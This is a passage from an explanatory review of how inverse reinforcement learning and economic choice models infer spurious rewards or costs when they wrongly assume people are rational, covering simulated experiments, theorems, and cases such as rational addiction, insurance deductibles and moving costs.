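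The limit can be quite loose. Suppose θ, the difference in value between two packets of peanuts, lies between −3 and 3, and the analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The smallest curvature in this range is 0.045, so 2 / c is about 44, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.67 points. Since the theorem limits the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29 per cent. If a shopper values the flashy packet one point less but always buys it because they don't see the other one, the divergence is 1.3. The limit on the error is then 7.6 points, which is more than the 6-point width of the range.

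Hong and colleagues also give an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause, which depends on the largest possible reward. People like Ben are therefore a problem only if their rewards are allowed to be very large. But this limit is loose too. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 points and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit is 500, while the divergence is only 1.6 when a model predicts odds of 99 to 1 and the person chooses by tossing a coin.

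### Tests on simulated and real people

Since the theoretical limits are so loose, Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of how large the errors tend to be. They simulated people crossing three small grids with lava in them. Reaching the goal was worth 3 points, and stopping at a nearer waypoint was worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this chance, which made them too keen to head for the distant goal, and others discounted the future too steeply and preferred the waypoint. The algorithm inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour, assuming they had neither bias. Its error grew less than proportionally as their behaviour diverged from the assumed model, and small divergences led to small errors.

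The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

Ten people also played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained an imitator on the pooled flights and used it as the true human policy. They then inferred the position of the pad by assuming that the human acted like a mixture of this imitator and a nearly perfect pilot. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitator's share of the mixture increased.

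This is encouraging, but the design favours a good result. When the mixture consists entirely of the imitator, the assumed model is identical to the process that generated the data, so the error has to be small. The experiment adds that the error falls without sudden jumps as the imitator's share grows. But real analysts can't mix the true policy into their models, so they have to guess what people get wrong, and a guess may fix one mistake while leaving another.

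Each of these experiments also infers only one number. An algorithm that can adjust only the position of the landing pad may put it in the wrong place, but it can't infer that the pilots want to crash. An algorithm can infer a spurious cause only if its model includes a parameter for it, such as the weight for the green badge on the headphones or the reward for clicking "reset".

### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

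Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so a single pair like Ann and Ben refutes it. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem is about the average error over many data sets from a person with one particular reward. As a compromise, Skalse and Abate sketch a guarantee that covers only a set of likely rewards. If 95 per cent of people have rewards in that set, and the analyst always picks a reward from it, the guarantee holds for at least 95 per cent of people. They suggest that simple rewards might form such a set, but don't show that people's rewards are simple.

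The size of the error also depends on the distance used. If the analyst mistakenly infers that the tea drinker prefers coffee by 0.01 points, the squared error is 0.0004 by Hong and colleagues' measure, while the STARC distance is 1. Hong and colleagues' measure better reflects how much the mistake matters to the tea drinker, but the STARC distance is more informative about what a planner will do, because a planner that maximises the inferred reward will serve coffee every time, however weak the inferred preference is. Hong and colleagues chose their measure partly because others may use the reward in unknown environments, where even small errors can have large effects. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will behave well.

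The most important difference is probably that Hong and colleagues assume only one value of θ best fits the person's behaviour. This rules out Ann and Ben's case, since two different rewards explain their behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong, but treat identifiability as a separate problem. The discount-rate theorem suggests that the two problems can't easily be separated, because it depends on rewards that look the same at one discount rate and different at another.

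Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues mostly leave unexamined. Hong and colleagues do show that it can fail, although it seems natural that making chocolate more rewarding wouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. In their counterexample, set on a grid of nine squares, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An analyst who sees the person go up has evidence for both a low θ and a high one, and a small mistake in the model could move the estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when log-concavity fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

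Later papers have sometimes cited only the negative results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to a wrong reward, but leaves out that the Boltzmann model often gets the best policies right. It also cites Hong and colleagues for the finding that tiny errors in the model can cause huge errors in the reward, without mentioning Theorem 3.

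### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Several newer theorems limit the error for particular kinds of mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes that the behavioural model is correct but that the analyst has to estimate the policy from limited data. In its limit on the reward error, the policy error is multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ), which is 50 when the discount rate γ is 0.98, and by factors for how well the data cover the relevant situations. The theorem is about ordinary differences between rewards, so it is compatible with the tea drinker's case.

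*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with comparisons in environments where the algorithm must estimate what it can't observe. Errors in these estimates bias the learned reward. The bias shrinks with the square root of the error, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 reduces the bias by a factor of about ten.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that knowing a learner's mistakes become rare over time generally isn't enough to infer all their preferences, because their choices may reveal little about how they rank the options they reject. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the largest error in the inferred reward has a limit that depends on how often they visit each state. However, according to the paper, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which a learner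 doesn't.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to a general guarantee. Its theorem covers people whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. For them, the inferred reward works as well in new environments as their own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. The theorem doesn't cover people who never vary their choices, because the method needs some randomness to identify the reward. It also doesn't help much with someone who forgets their password on 70 per cent of visits, because the reward that fits their behaviour includes the spurious 3.3 points for clicking "reset" and so isn't close to their true one.

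## What do IRL experiments infer about people who are biased or badly informed?

Most experiments on this question use simulated people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that researchers can't measure the error in an inferred reward without knowing the true reward, which they can't observe in a real person. They could ask the person, but then they would need a theory of how people's answers relate to what they want, and they might never find out if that theory was wrong. In a simulation, researchers choose both the reward and the bias. The results show what an algorithm infers from a given bias, but not how often real people have that bias.

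### Putting off work and giving in to donuts

Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. The algorithm is given the utility of working and has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

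A perfectly rational person would never do this. If R is worth more than the effort of the work, she should start on the first day, and if it is worth less, she should never start. But a hyperbolic discounter might behave like Alice. Suppose R is 2.4, the reward arrives a day after the work, and her impatience k is 1 per day. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4 / 2 = 0.2 to her. Working tomorrow seems worth −1 / 2 + 2.4 / 3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every morning until the ninth, when the only alternative to working is getting nothing. With this k, any reward between 2 and 3 leads to the same delay, so Alice may value the finished paper at more than twice the effort of writing it.

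Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After she has relaxed for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it on the last day, a low R no longer explains her behaviour, but a high R doesn't explain the first eight days. Only a lot of noise can account for both. Very noisy choices contain almost no information about R, so the estimate returns to roughly where it started. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

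Steinhardt and Evans don't give Alice a true R, so we can't calculate the exact error. But if she is the discounter described above, then on day six the first model assigns high probability to the wrong conclusion about whether the paper is worth writing. A digital assistant that relied on that model might stop reminding her of the deadline.

The same kind of discounting can make people give in to temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) drew walks on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. On one walk, someone takes the shortest route toward the café but goes into a donut shop along the way instead. Someone who wanted donuts all along would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start. The route makes sense if the person preferred the café but didn't foresee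 how tempting the donuts would be from nearby. On another walk, the person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, which someone might do if they foresaw the temptation.

The researchers' model infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. According to this model, the first walker either chooses almost at random or gave in to temptation. If they gave in, they must like the café more than the donuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or they would have walked past the donut shop.

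In the main test, the same person goes out three times and ends up getting donuts twice and going to the café once. A model without time-inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model, which includes time-inconsistency, assigns a 59 per cent probability to their preferring the café.

The researchers made up the walks, so there is no true preference to compare this with. Instead, they asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their model, but the evidence is weak. By the usual formula, the margin of error for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 percentage points, twice what the paper gives, so people in general may be evenly split. An even split would still be evidence against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be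 the preferred one.

One group of 120 judges knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. Judges without this background more often wrote that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or an ordinary preference, such as liking the other branch better. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces such walks only for a narrow range of preferences. So even a model that includes the right bias may need information from outside the observed behaviour to identify it as the explanation.

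### The same bias can help or mislead

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of the calculation a perfectly rational person would make. For example, optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and short-sighted people ignore everything more than a few steps ahead. The simulated people acted in 20 small, randomly generated environments, and the algorithm had to infer which of 64 candidate rewards each person had.

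When the algorithm was given the exact bias and 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at the right strength, make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

This fits Skalse and colleagues' finding that Boltzmann errors show how far apart rewards are, while error-free choices show only their order. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases, Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward completely while rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

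The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two cars, and the algorithm has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever the weight. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead go off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. The algorithm typically gave the true weight a probability of 50 per cent for the short-sighted drivers and 25 per cent, no better than guessing, for the far-sighted ones.

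All this requires the algorithm to have a correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues also ran the inference on biased people while assuming those people were Boltzmann-rational. The resulting errors were much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another, and sometimes ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities would have given better results.

One example is a short-sighted walker on a grid of ice with holes in it. The grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The walker plans at most four steps ahead, so they consider only the bottom reward and go there. A Boltzmann-rational walker would take this path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. The algorithm therefore infers that the walker likes the bottom reward about as much as the top one, or more, even if they would much prefer the top one and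 didn't plan far enough ahead to consider it.

A simplified version shows how this can be worse than inferring nothing. Suppose the top reward is worth 4 points and the bottom one 1 point, and the walker makes a single final choice between them. With β = 10, the value Chan and colleagues assumed in the random environments, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the bottom reward about once in ten trillion times. If a short-sighted walker chose it even once, that would therefore practically rule out their true reward. An algorithm that learned nothing and considered the grid experiment's 25 possible rewards equally likely would have given the true one a 4 per cent chance.

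But if the algorithm knows the walker is short-sighted, the bias helps it infer the rewards. In another example on this grid, the larger reward is always worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational walker goes for the larger reward in both cases, but a short-sighted one goes for the smaller reward only when it is worth 1, so the algorithm can infer its value from the walker's choice.

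A model of the bias doesn't have to be exact to outperform the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was enough. Even modeling one kind of short-sightedness as another helped, such as treating a limit on the number of planning steps as a steep discount rate.

Each simulated person in Chan and colleagues' experiments had only one bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* points out that real people have many at once, including some that nobody has modelled yet. The experiments are good evidence that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality can make inferences much worse, but they don't show that real people's biases help analysts more than they hinder them.

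### Options the person never considered

The robot that watched the peanut shopper was wrong about which packets the shopper was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test how harmful such mistakes are. A simulated person shows a robot a path across a grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The robot is given the goal's value, 2 points, and has to infer the value the person places on lava and on time spent on the grid. The person shows the best path among those they consider, but the robot assumes they chose from a different set of paths.

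Freedman and colleagues measured the robot's regret, which here means how much true reward it loses compared with a robot that knows the right set. They sorted the mistakes by whether the person had considered the best path of all, and by how the two sets overlapped:

| Did the person consider the best path? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's paths | 0.04 |
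| Yes | Adds paths the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds paths the person didn't consider | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

A negative number means that the mistake helped. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel out if the person would show the same path from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's. These mistakes are therefore harmless on average, but any particular one can still do damage.

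The last kind is by far the worst. In the paper's example, the person considers only two paths, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believes that the person could also have chosen several shorter paths with less lava. Because the demonstrated path is the worst of the paths it thinks were available, the robot infers that the person likes both lava and long walks, when they dislike both.

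If the robot's list includes every path the person considered, this complete reversal usually can't happen, because the person rejected at least one worse path that is also on the robot's list. But this requires the person to have considered at least two paths. The peanut shopper's case belongs in the fourth row of the table, but they noticed only one packet, and the robot saw them buy the worst packet on its list.

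The average regret of 2.06 is imprecise because it comes from 24 trials, and a few with very high regret account for most of it. The worst had a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero in each of the five groups because the mistake often didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its route.

Those choice sets were random, so Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic mistake. People may assume that a path has to end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests it. The robot treats the goal as one source of reward among others, so it also considers a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person's best path to the goal goes through some lava, and the robot infers from this that they mind lava less than they really do. The regret was 0.67, about a third of what the goal is worth.

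Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure which options a person had should assume a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot already assumed too large a set.

### Drivers who overlook ice

People can also consider the right options but overlook something that affects how those options turn out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice. The driver gets 100 points for reaching a destination, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice has no reward or penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. The simulated driver often drives straight over ice that an attentive driver would avoid.

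The researchers then applied IRL to 100 of these trips. They gave the algorithm the true rewards but let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. The true bonus was zero, so any other value would mean the algorithm had inferred a spurious desire.

Even with this freedom, the algorithm couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour. The original driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often. The fitted driver mostly used the first gap, behaved more erratically and sometimes didn't reach the destination. An analyst who simulated the fitted driver could therefore have noticed the problem. The mismatch arose because the reward still had little freedom. With a separate bonus for every square and every action, a model can fit such behaviour perfectly, as it did with the forgotten passwords.

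Banerjee and colleagues propose to infer what the driver pays attention to instead. They tested this on 215 simulated drivers with attentional biases, in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other cars followed the paths of real traffic. The method was given each driver's preferences, and it recovered the biases fairly well from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving in total. They describe a test on human behaviour as an important next step.

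Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, did something similar for memory. They simulated people who forget what they have seen while navigating, and inferred the limits of those people's memory from fewer than 100 steps. Both papers show that inattention and forgetting can leave recognisable traces in behaviour. These traces are harder to recognise when the person's reward is also unknown, because a model can then attribute the same behaviour either to the reward or to a lapse in attention or memory.

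### Evidence from real behaviour

Few IRL studies seem to infer an implausible reward from real human behaviour and then trace it to the assumption that people are rational, and none of the recent studies below does. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust find "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

IRL may still often infer spurious rewards from real people. Researchers usually judge IRL models by how well they predict behaviour, and a model can predict well with a false reward. According to Rawat and Rust, for example, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a test sample. This accuracy is useful for navigation, but it doesn't show whether the drivers preferred those routes for the reasons in the model.

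Incomplete health records can also cause errors in IRL. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors correctly choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. Standard IRL might infer that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of B would be ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1 points. The doctors in this example are rational, and the error comes from assuming that the records contain everything they knew.

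Benac and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to be nearly optimal, and applied it to real data from intensive care units. But the method assumes that the doctors are experts who act nearly optimally, so if some of them had a systematic bias, its effects would look like missing information. The method therefore can't show that a strange reward came from a false assumption of rationality.

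Experiments on animals can provide an outside check on the inferred reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred a reward from the recorded movements of mice that explored an arena without any explicit reward, then compared it with measurements of dopamine, a chemical involved in how brains process reward. The paper reports that the average inferred reward was correlated with the average dopamine signal. This is better evidence than accurate predictions of movement alone, because the dopamine measurements are separate from the movement data. But the researchers chose the shape of their reward distribution partly because earlier studies had found that shape in dopamine signals, so a match in shape is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A correlation also can't rule out that part of the inferred reward is spurious.

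Games are probably the best place to look for spurious rewards in people, because we have a good idea of what the players want. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, the researchers knew where the players were trying to land. Players' goals are also fairly clear in professional sport, which can be studied on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), which found that professional players serve in ways that don't maximise their chances of winning. The researchers assumed that servers care only about winning the game, used their choices to infer what they believe about the effects of serving in different directions, and concluded that those beliefs are distorted.

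Suppose an analyst had instead assumed that the players' beliefs were accurate. If the model allowed rewards for the direction of a serve, the analyst could have inferred from the same serves that the players liked serving to one side, even when this lost them points. Hardly anyone would believe this about tennis, but a similar conclusion might seem reasonable if the data came from shopping or medical treatment, where people's aims are less obvious.

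## Which implausible costs and desires have economists inferred from real behaviour?

Economists have long inferred people's costs and desires from records of shopping, insurance and smoking, using models closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some of the estimates are hard to believe, and other economists have since checked several of them.

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is the classic example of the method. Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust used ten years of records to infer how costly Zurcher considered replacing an engine and maintaining an ageing one. In IRL terms, the state is the engine's mileage, the actions are keeping and replacing it, and the reward is minus the cost. The choice rule has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality.

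If Zurcher kept old engines for a long time, he may have thought replacements very expensive or cared little about future breakdowns. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that choices alone can't separate such explanations. The analyst has to fix the discount rate in advance or add a restriction, for example by finding something that changes a person's future without changing what they get today.

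### Addicted to milk

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) proposed that people plan their addictions. In their model, the more someone has smoked in the past, the more they enjoy each additional cigarette. Smokers know this and choose the lifetime pattern of smoking that suits them best. If that is true, they have already taken the harm to themselves into account, and the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm to others.

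To test the theory, economists usually fit an equation like this one to data on consumption c and price p in each period t:

c(t) = a + b · c(t−1) + d · c(t+1) − e · p(t)

The theory predicts that b is positive, because past smoking makes smoking more enjoyable. It also predicts that d is positive, because keeping up the habit now is worth more to someone who expects to smoke a lot next year. The ratio d / b should equal the discount rate γ.

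Cigarette data seemed to support the theory. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. They also estimated that a 10 per cent rise lasting one period reduces smoking by about 0.7 per cent in the period before it, as if smokers had anticipated the rise.

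Some economists found the theory absurd anyway. In a message Gelman (2009) posted on a statistics blog, Ole Rogeberg complains that, under the theory, people inject more and more heroin because they've worked out that this is the best plan for their lives.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, raised a more damaging objection by applying the test to products that nobody is addicted to. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and in the Canadian data milk looked more addictive than cigarettes.

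The main reason is that consumption of most products changes slowly. Suppose that the price of milk is constant, and that each year's consumption differs from its long-run average by ρ times the previous year's difference, plus a random shock. Nobody in this example is addicted or plans ahead. But this year's consumption still resembles both last year's and next year's, so an ordinary regression gives

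b = d = ρ / (1 + ρ²)

If ρ is 0.9, both coefficients are 0.50. Their ratio is 1, so milk drinkers appear to care as much about next year as about this one. The coefficient on next year's consumption, which is supposed to measure planning, is positive here only because next year's consumption partly depends on this year's.

Economists knew that including past and future consumption in this equation could bias its estimates. To try to avoid this, they used only the part of that consumption that prices explain. In Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false evidence of addiction was still likely when consumption was very persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

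Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggest another reason for strange results, particularly the odd discount rates that researchers often get. Many paths of consumption satisfy the equation, and on nearly all of them consumption eventually explodes. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, therefore derive a different equation from the one stable path. It replaces next year's consumption with next year's price, which should matter only to people who look ahead. They applied it to the same Canadian data:

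| Product | Coefficient on last year's consumption | Coefficient on next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.136 (0.120) |

All four products show persistence, but the coefficient on next year's price is significantly different from zero only for cigarettes. This is weaker evidence about milk than about cigarettes, because the milk coefficient is twice as large as the cigarette one and the data are too imprecise to show that milk drinkers ignore future prices.

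In *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status*, Reed, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with monthly purchases by thousands of American households. With the old equation, low-fat milk again appeared addictive. When they allowed households to differ, more than 20 per cent appeared addicted to milk, and a similar share to soda. With Dragone and Raggi's equation, only 1.01 per cent of households appeared addicted to soda, few enough to be due to chance.

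Smokers may still look ahead, despite the milk result. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, call the earlier evidence "very fragile" but offer a better test. They looked at tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found that smoking fell after the announcements. Such an increase changes the future price of cigarettes but not today's price, so it is the kind of restriction that Magnac and Thesmar's result requires.

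Smokers can look ahead without following a consistent lifetime plan. A smoker who expects to give in to cravings next year may also respond to an announced tax, and might welcome it as a way to quit. In *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, Tiezzi (2020) points out that the standard equation can't distinguish these smokers from Becker and Murphy's planners, and extends it to test for one kind of inconsistency. Data on Russian smokers didn't rule out consistent planning. In a later paper, Piccoli rejects a special weakness for immediate rewards among both young and adult smokers, but finds that the young discount the future much more than adults do. Their priorities will therefore change as they age, which a single consistent plan doesn't allow. Both papers build on the standard theory's equations, so it would be useful to run their tests on milk.

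### Buyers who seem to ignore next year

Hausman (1979), in *Individual Discount Rates and the Purchase and Utilization of Energy-Using Durables*, used households' air conditioner purchases to infer how much they value the future. Efficient air conditioners cost more to buy but less to run. Hausman assumed that buyers weigh the extra price against the savings they expect, and found that their choices implied a discount rate of about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, $120 next year is worth $100 today, which corresponds to a γ of 0.83. In a comment on the paper, Gately (1980) calculated rates of 45 to 300 per cent for refrigerators.

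These rates look implausibly high compared with the interest people earn on savings or pay on most loans, but inattention can easily produce them. Suppose an efficient refrigerator costs $100 more and saves $30 a year for ten years. An attentive buyer turns it down only if their discount rate is above 27 per cent, but a buyer who notices only half of the savings turns it down at any rate above 8 per cent. An analyst who assumes that everyone notices all the savings will mistake the second buyer's oversight for extreme impatience.

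Some of the impatience may be real. Hausman found that the implied discount rate was higher for poorer households, who often can't borrow cheaply. Buyers may also doubt the promised savings or expect to move before recovering the extra cost. These reasons would make the refusal sensible, although distrust of the label isn't impatience.

One way to find out is to look for the same trait elsewhere, since someone who heavily discounts next year's electricity bill should also discount next year's petrol. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, studied how car prices and sales respond to changes in petrol prices, and found little evidence that buyers undervalue future fuel costs. Car buyers may notice running costs more because drivers see the price of petrol every week, but even then the refrigerator estimates wouldn't measure a general attitude to the future.

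### Too afraid to risk $500

A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the customer pays. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined the deductibles American households chose for home insurance. Customers who chose a $500 deductible over a $1,000 one typically paid about $100 a year more. They had less than a 5 per cent chance of making a claim, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

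In the standard model, people pay more than the average value of insurance because they dislike risk. Take a household that is just willing to pay $100 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $500. If its risk aversion r doesn't depend on its wealth, r has to satisfy

e^(100r) = 0.95 + 0.05 · e^(500r)

which gives r = 0.0055 per dollar. A household with this much risk aversion would refuse to toss a coin for a loss of $130 or a gain of a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so general risk aversion can't be the main reason for choosing the low deductible.

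The household may instead misjudge the risk. If it believed the chance of a claim was 20 per cent, the extra cover would be worth exactly $100 to it, even if it didn't mind risk. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) fitted a model with both risk aversion and distorted probabilities to choices of deductible, and found that the distortions played a large part. The data can't show whether people are mistaken about the probabilities or know them and still give them too much weight.

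The hidden cost could also be real, because some households would struggle to find an extra $500 after a burst pipe. But a household that put aside the $100 each year would have the money after five years, so this explanation works best for people who also can't save.

### Staying in the wrong health plan

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) examines why employees of a large American firm stayed in health plans that no longer suited them. The firm introduced a new set of plans and made everyone choose one. In later years, employees stayed in the same plan by default, even though premiums had changed a lot.

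To see how much the default matters, Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 new employees who were almost identical demographically. One group joined just before premiums rose, and many had comprehensive insurance as their default. The other group joined a year later and had to choose at the new prices. The later group was much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, Handel writes in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). An economist using a model with no term for the default would infer that the earlier group liked comprehensive insurance more.

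Handel's model does include such a term, which subtracts a fixed amount from the value of every plan except the current one. It also allows for differences in health and risk aversion. Employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year through inertia. If this were literally the cost of switching, and switching took four hours, it would come to about $500 an hour. For some employees, the old plan had become worse than another one whatever happened to their health, and most of them still kept it.

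The main health plans Handel compared gave access to the same doctors and differed only in financial terms, so the real burdens that switching can bring beyond paperwork, such as having to find a new doctor, don't explain his result well. Handel calls the effect inertia, a term that also covers people who never looked at the new prices.

Keener (2022) estimated that switching costs are significantly lower after a plan raises its premium by a large amount, which is some evidence for inattention. A higher premium doesn't make switching any easier, so a fixed switching cost doesn't predict this drop. The drop would make sense if a large increase prompts people to look at the alternatives. Keener found no similar effect when a plan changed which doctors it covered, perhaps because customers are less likely to notice that.

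If the switching cost is real, policies that push people to switch impose it on them. If people just haven't looked, a reminder could save them a lot of money at little cost. But in Handel's simulations, better individual choices led healthy people to leave comprehensive insurance, which raised premiums for those who stayed and made employees worse off overall. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimated inertia costs at 44 per cent of average premiums in California's insurance exchange and found the opposite overall result. Eliminating inertia there would make insurers compete harder, reducing average premiums by 13.2 per cent and increasing welfare by $902 per person a year.

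### The $312,000 move

*The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (Kennan and Walker, 2011) uses a long-running American survey to study how young men choose which state to live in. Its model assumes that people compare the incomes they could expect in every state, allowing for later moves. Most people never move, although many could earn more elsewhere, so the model can only fit the data with a large moving cost. The estimated cost for the average mover is about $312,000 in 2010 dollars.

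Actual expenses are much lower. According to Worldwide ERC's *US Domestic Transfer Volume and Cost Report 2022*, a permanent job transfer within the country cost an average of $85,466 for a homeowner and $33,532 for a renter. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap between the inferred and actual costs.

But Kennan and Walker state that the $312,000 ignores "payoff shocks", the random personal reasons for preferring one place to another in a given year. When they count these reasons as part of the cost, the average cost of moving is negative, because people tend to move when they have a strong reason to go. The $312,000 is closer to the compensation an average person would want for leaving at an arbitrary time, and they don't interpret it as the amount that movers pay.

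Even with that interpretation, the figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the movers. Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, traces this to the assumption that everyone gets a fresh, independent set of payoff shocks in every period. Suppose there are 50 equally attractive states. If moving were free, 98 per cent of people would leave their state every year, because the best of the 50 new draws would be at home only one time in 50. About 3 per cent of Americans actually moved between states in 2024. With β = 1, the cost that reduces 98 per cent to 3 per cent is

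ln(49 · 0.97 / 0.03) = 7.4

If the analyst uses months instead of years, about 0.25 per cent of people move in each period, and the estimated cost rises to 9.9. The people and their moves are the same, but the model now assumes they have twelve times as many reasons to leave, so a higher cost is needed to explain why they don't move more often.

The estimated cost of moving also depends on how the analyst divides the map. Howard imagines splitting the United States into two regions, one of even-numbered houses and one of odd-numbered houses. About 43 per cent of people changed house over five years, so roughly 21.5 per cent would have moved between the two regions, which implies an average cost of 1.3 on the same scale. If every house is its own region, the average cost is at least 7.2. Howard proves that the average cost depends on how hard it is for the analyst to predict where people will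 live next. An analyst who knows people's birthplaces can predict their moves better, and so will estimate a lower cost.

Many uses of these models remain valid despite this criticism. Howard finds that predictions about the effects of a regional shock mostly don't depend on such choices. The main exception is a policy that reduces moving costs by a percentage. Halving a cost of $312,000 would appear to save $156,000 per move, so an analyst who took the estimate literally would greatly exaggerate the policy's benefit.

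*New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move* (Ransom, 2026) reviews other reasons people might stay where they are. They may not know about opportunities elsewhere, or may have no job offer there. When Schmutz and Sidibé (2019) added job search to a model of moving costs, the estimated costs fell by an order of magnitude. People may also have a lasting attachment to where they live, for instance because their family is there.

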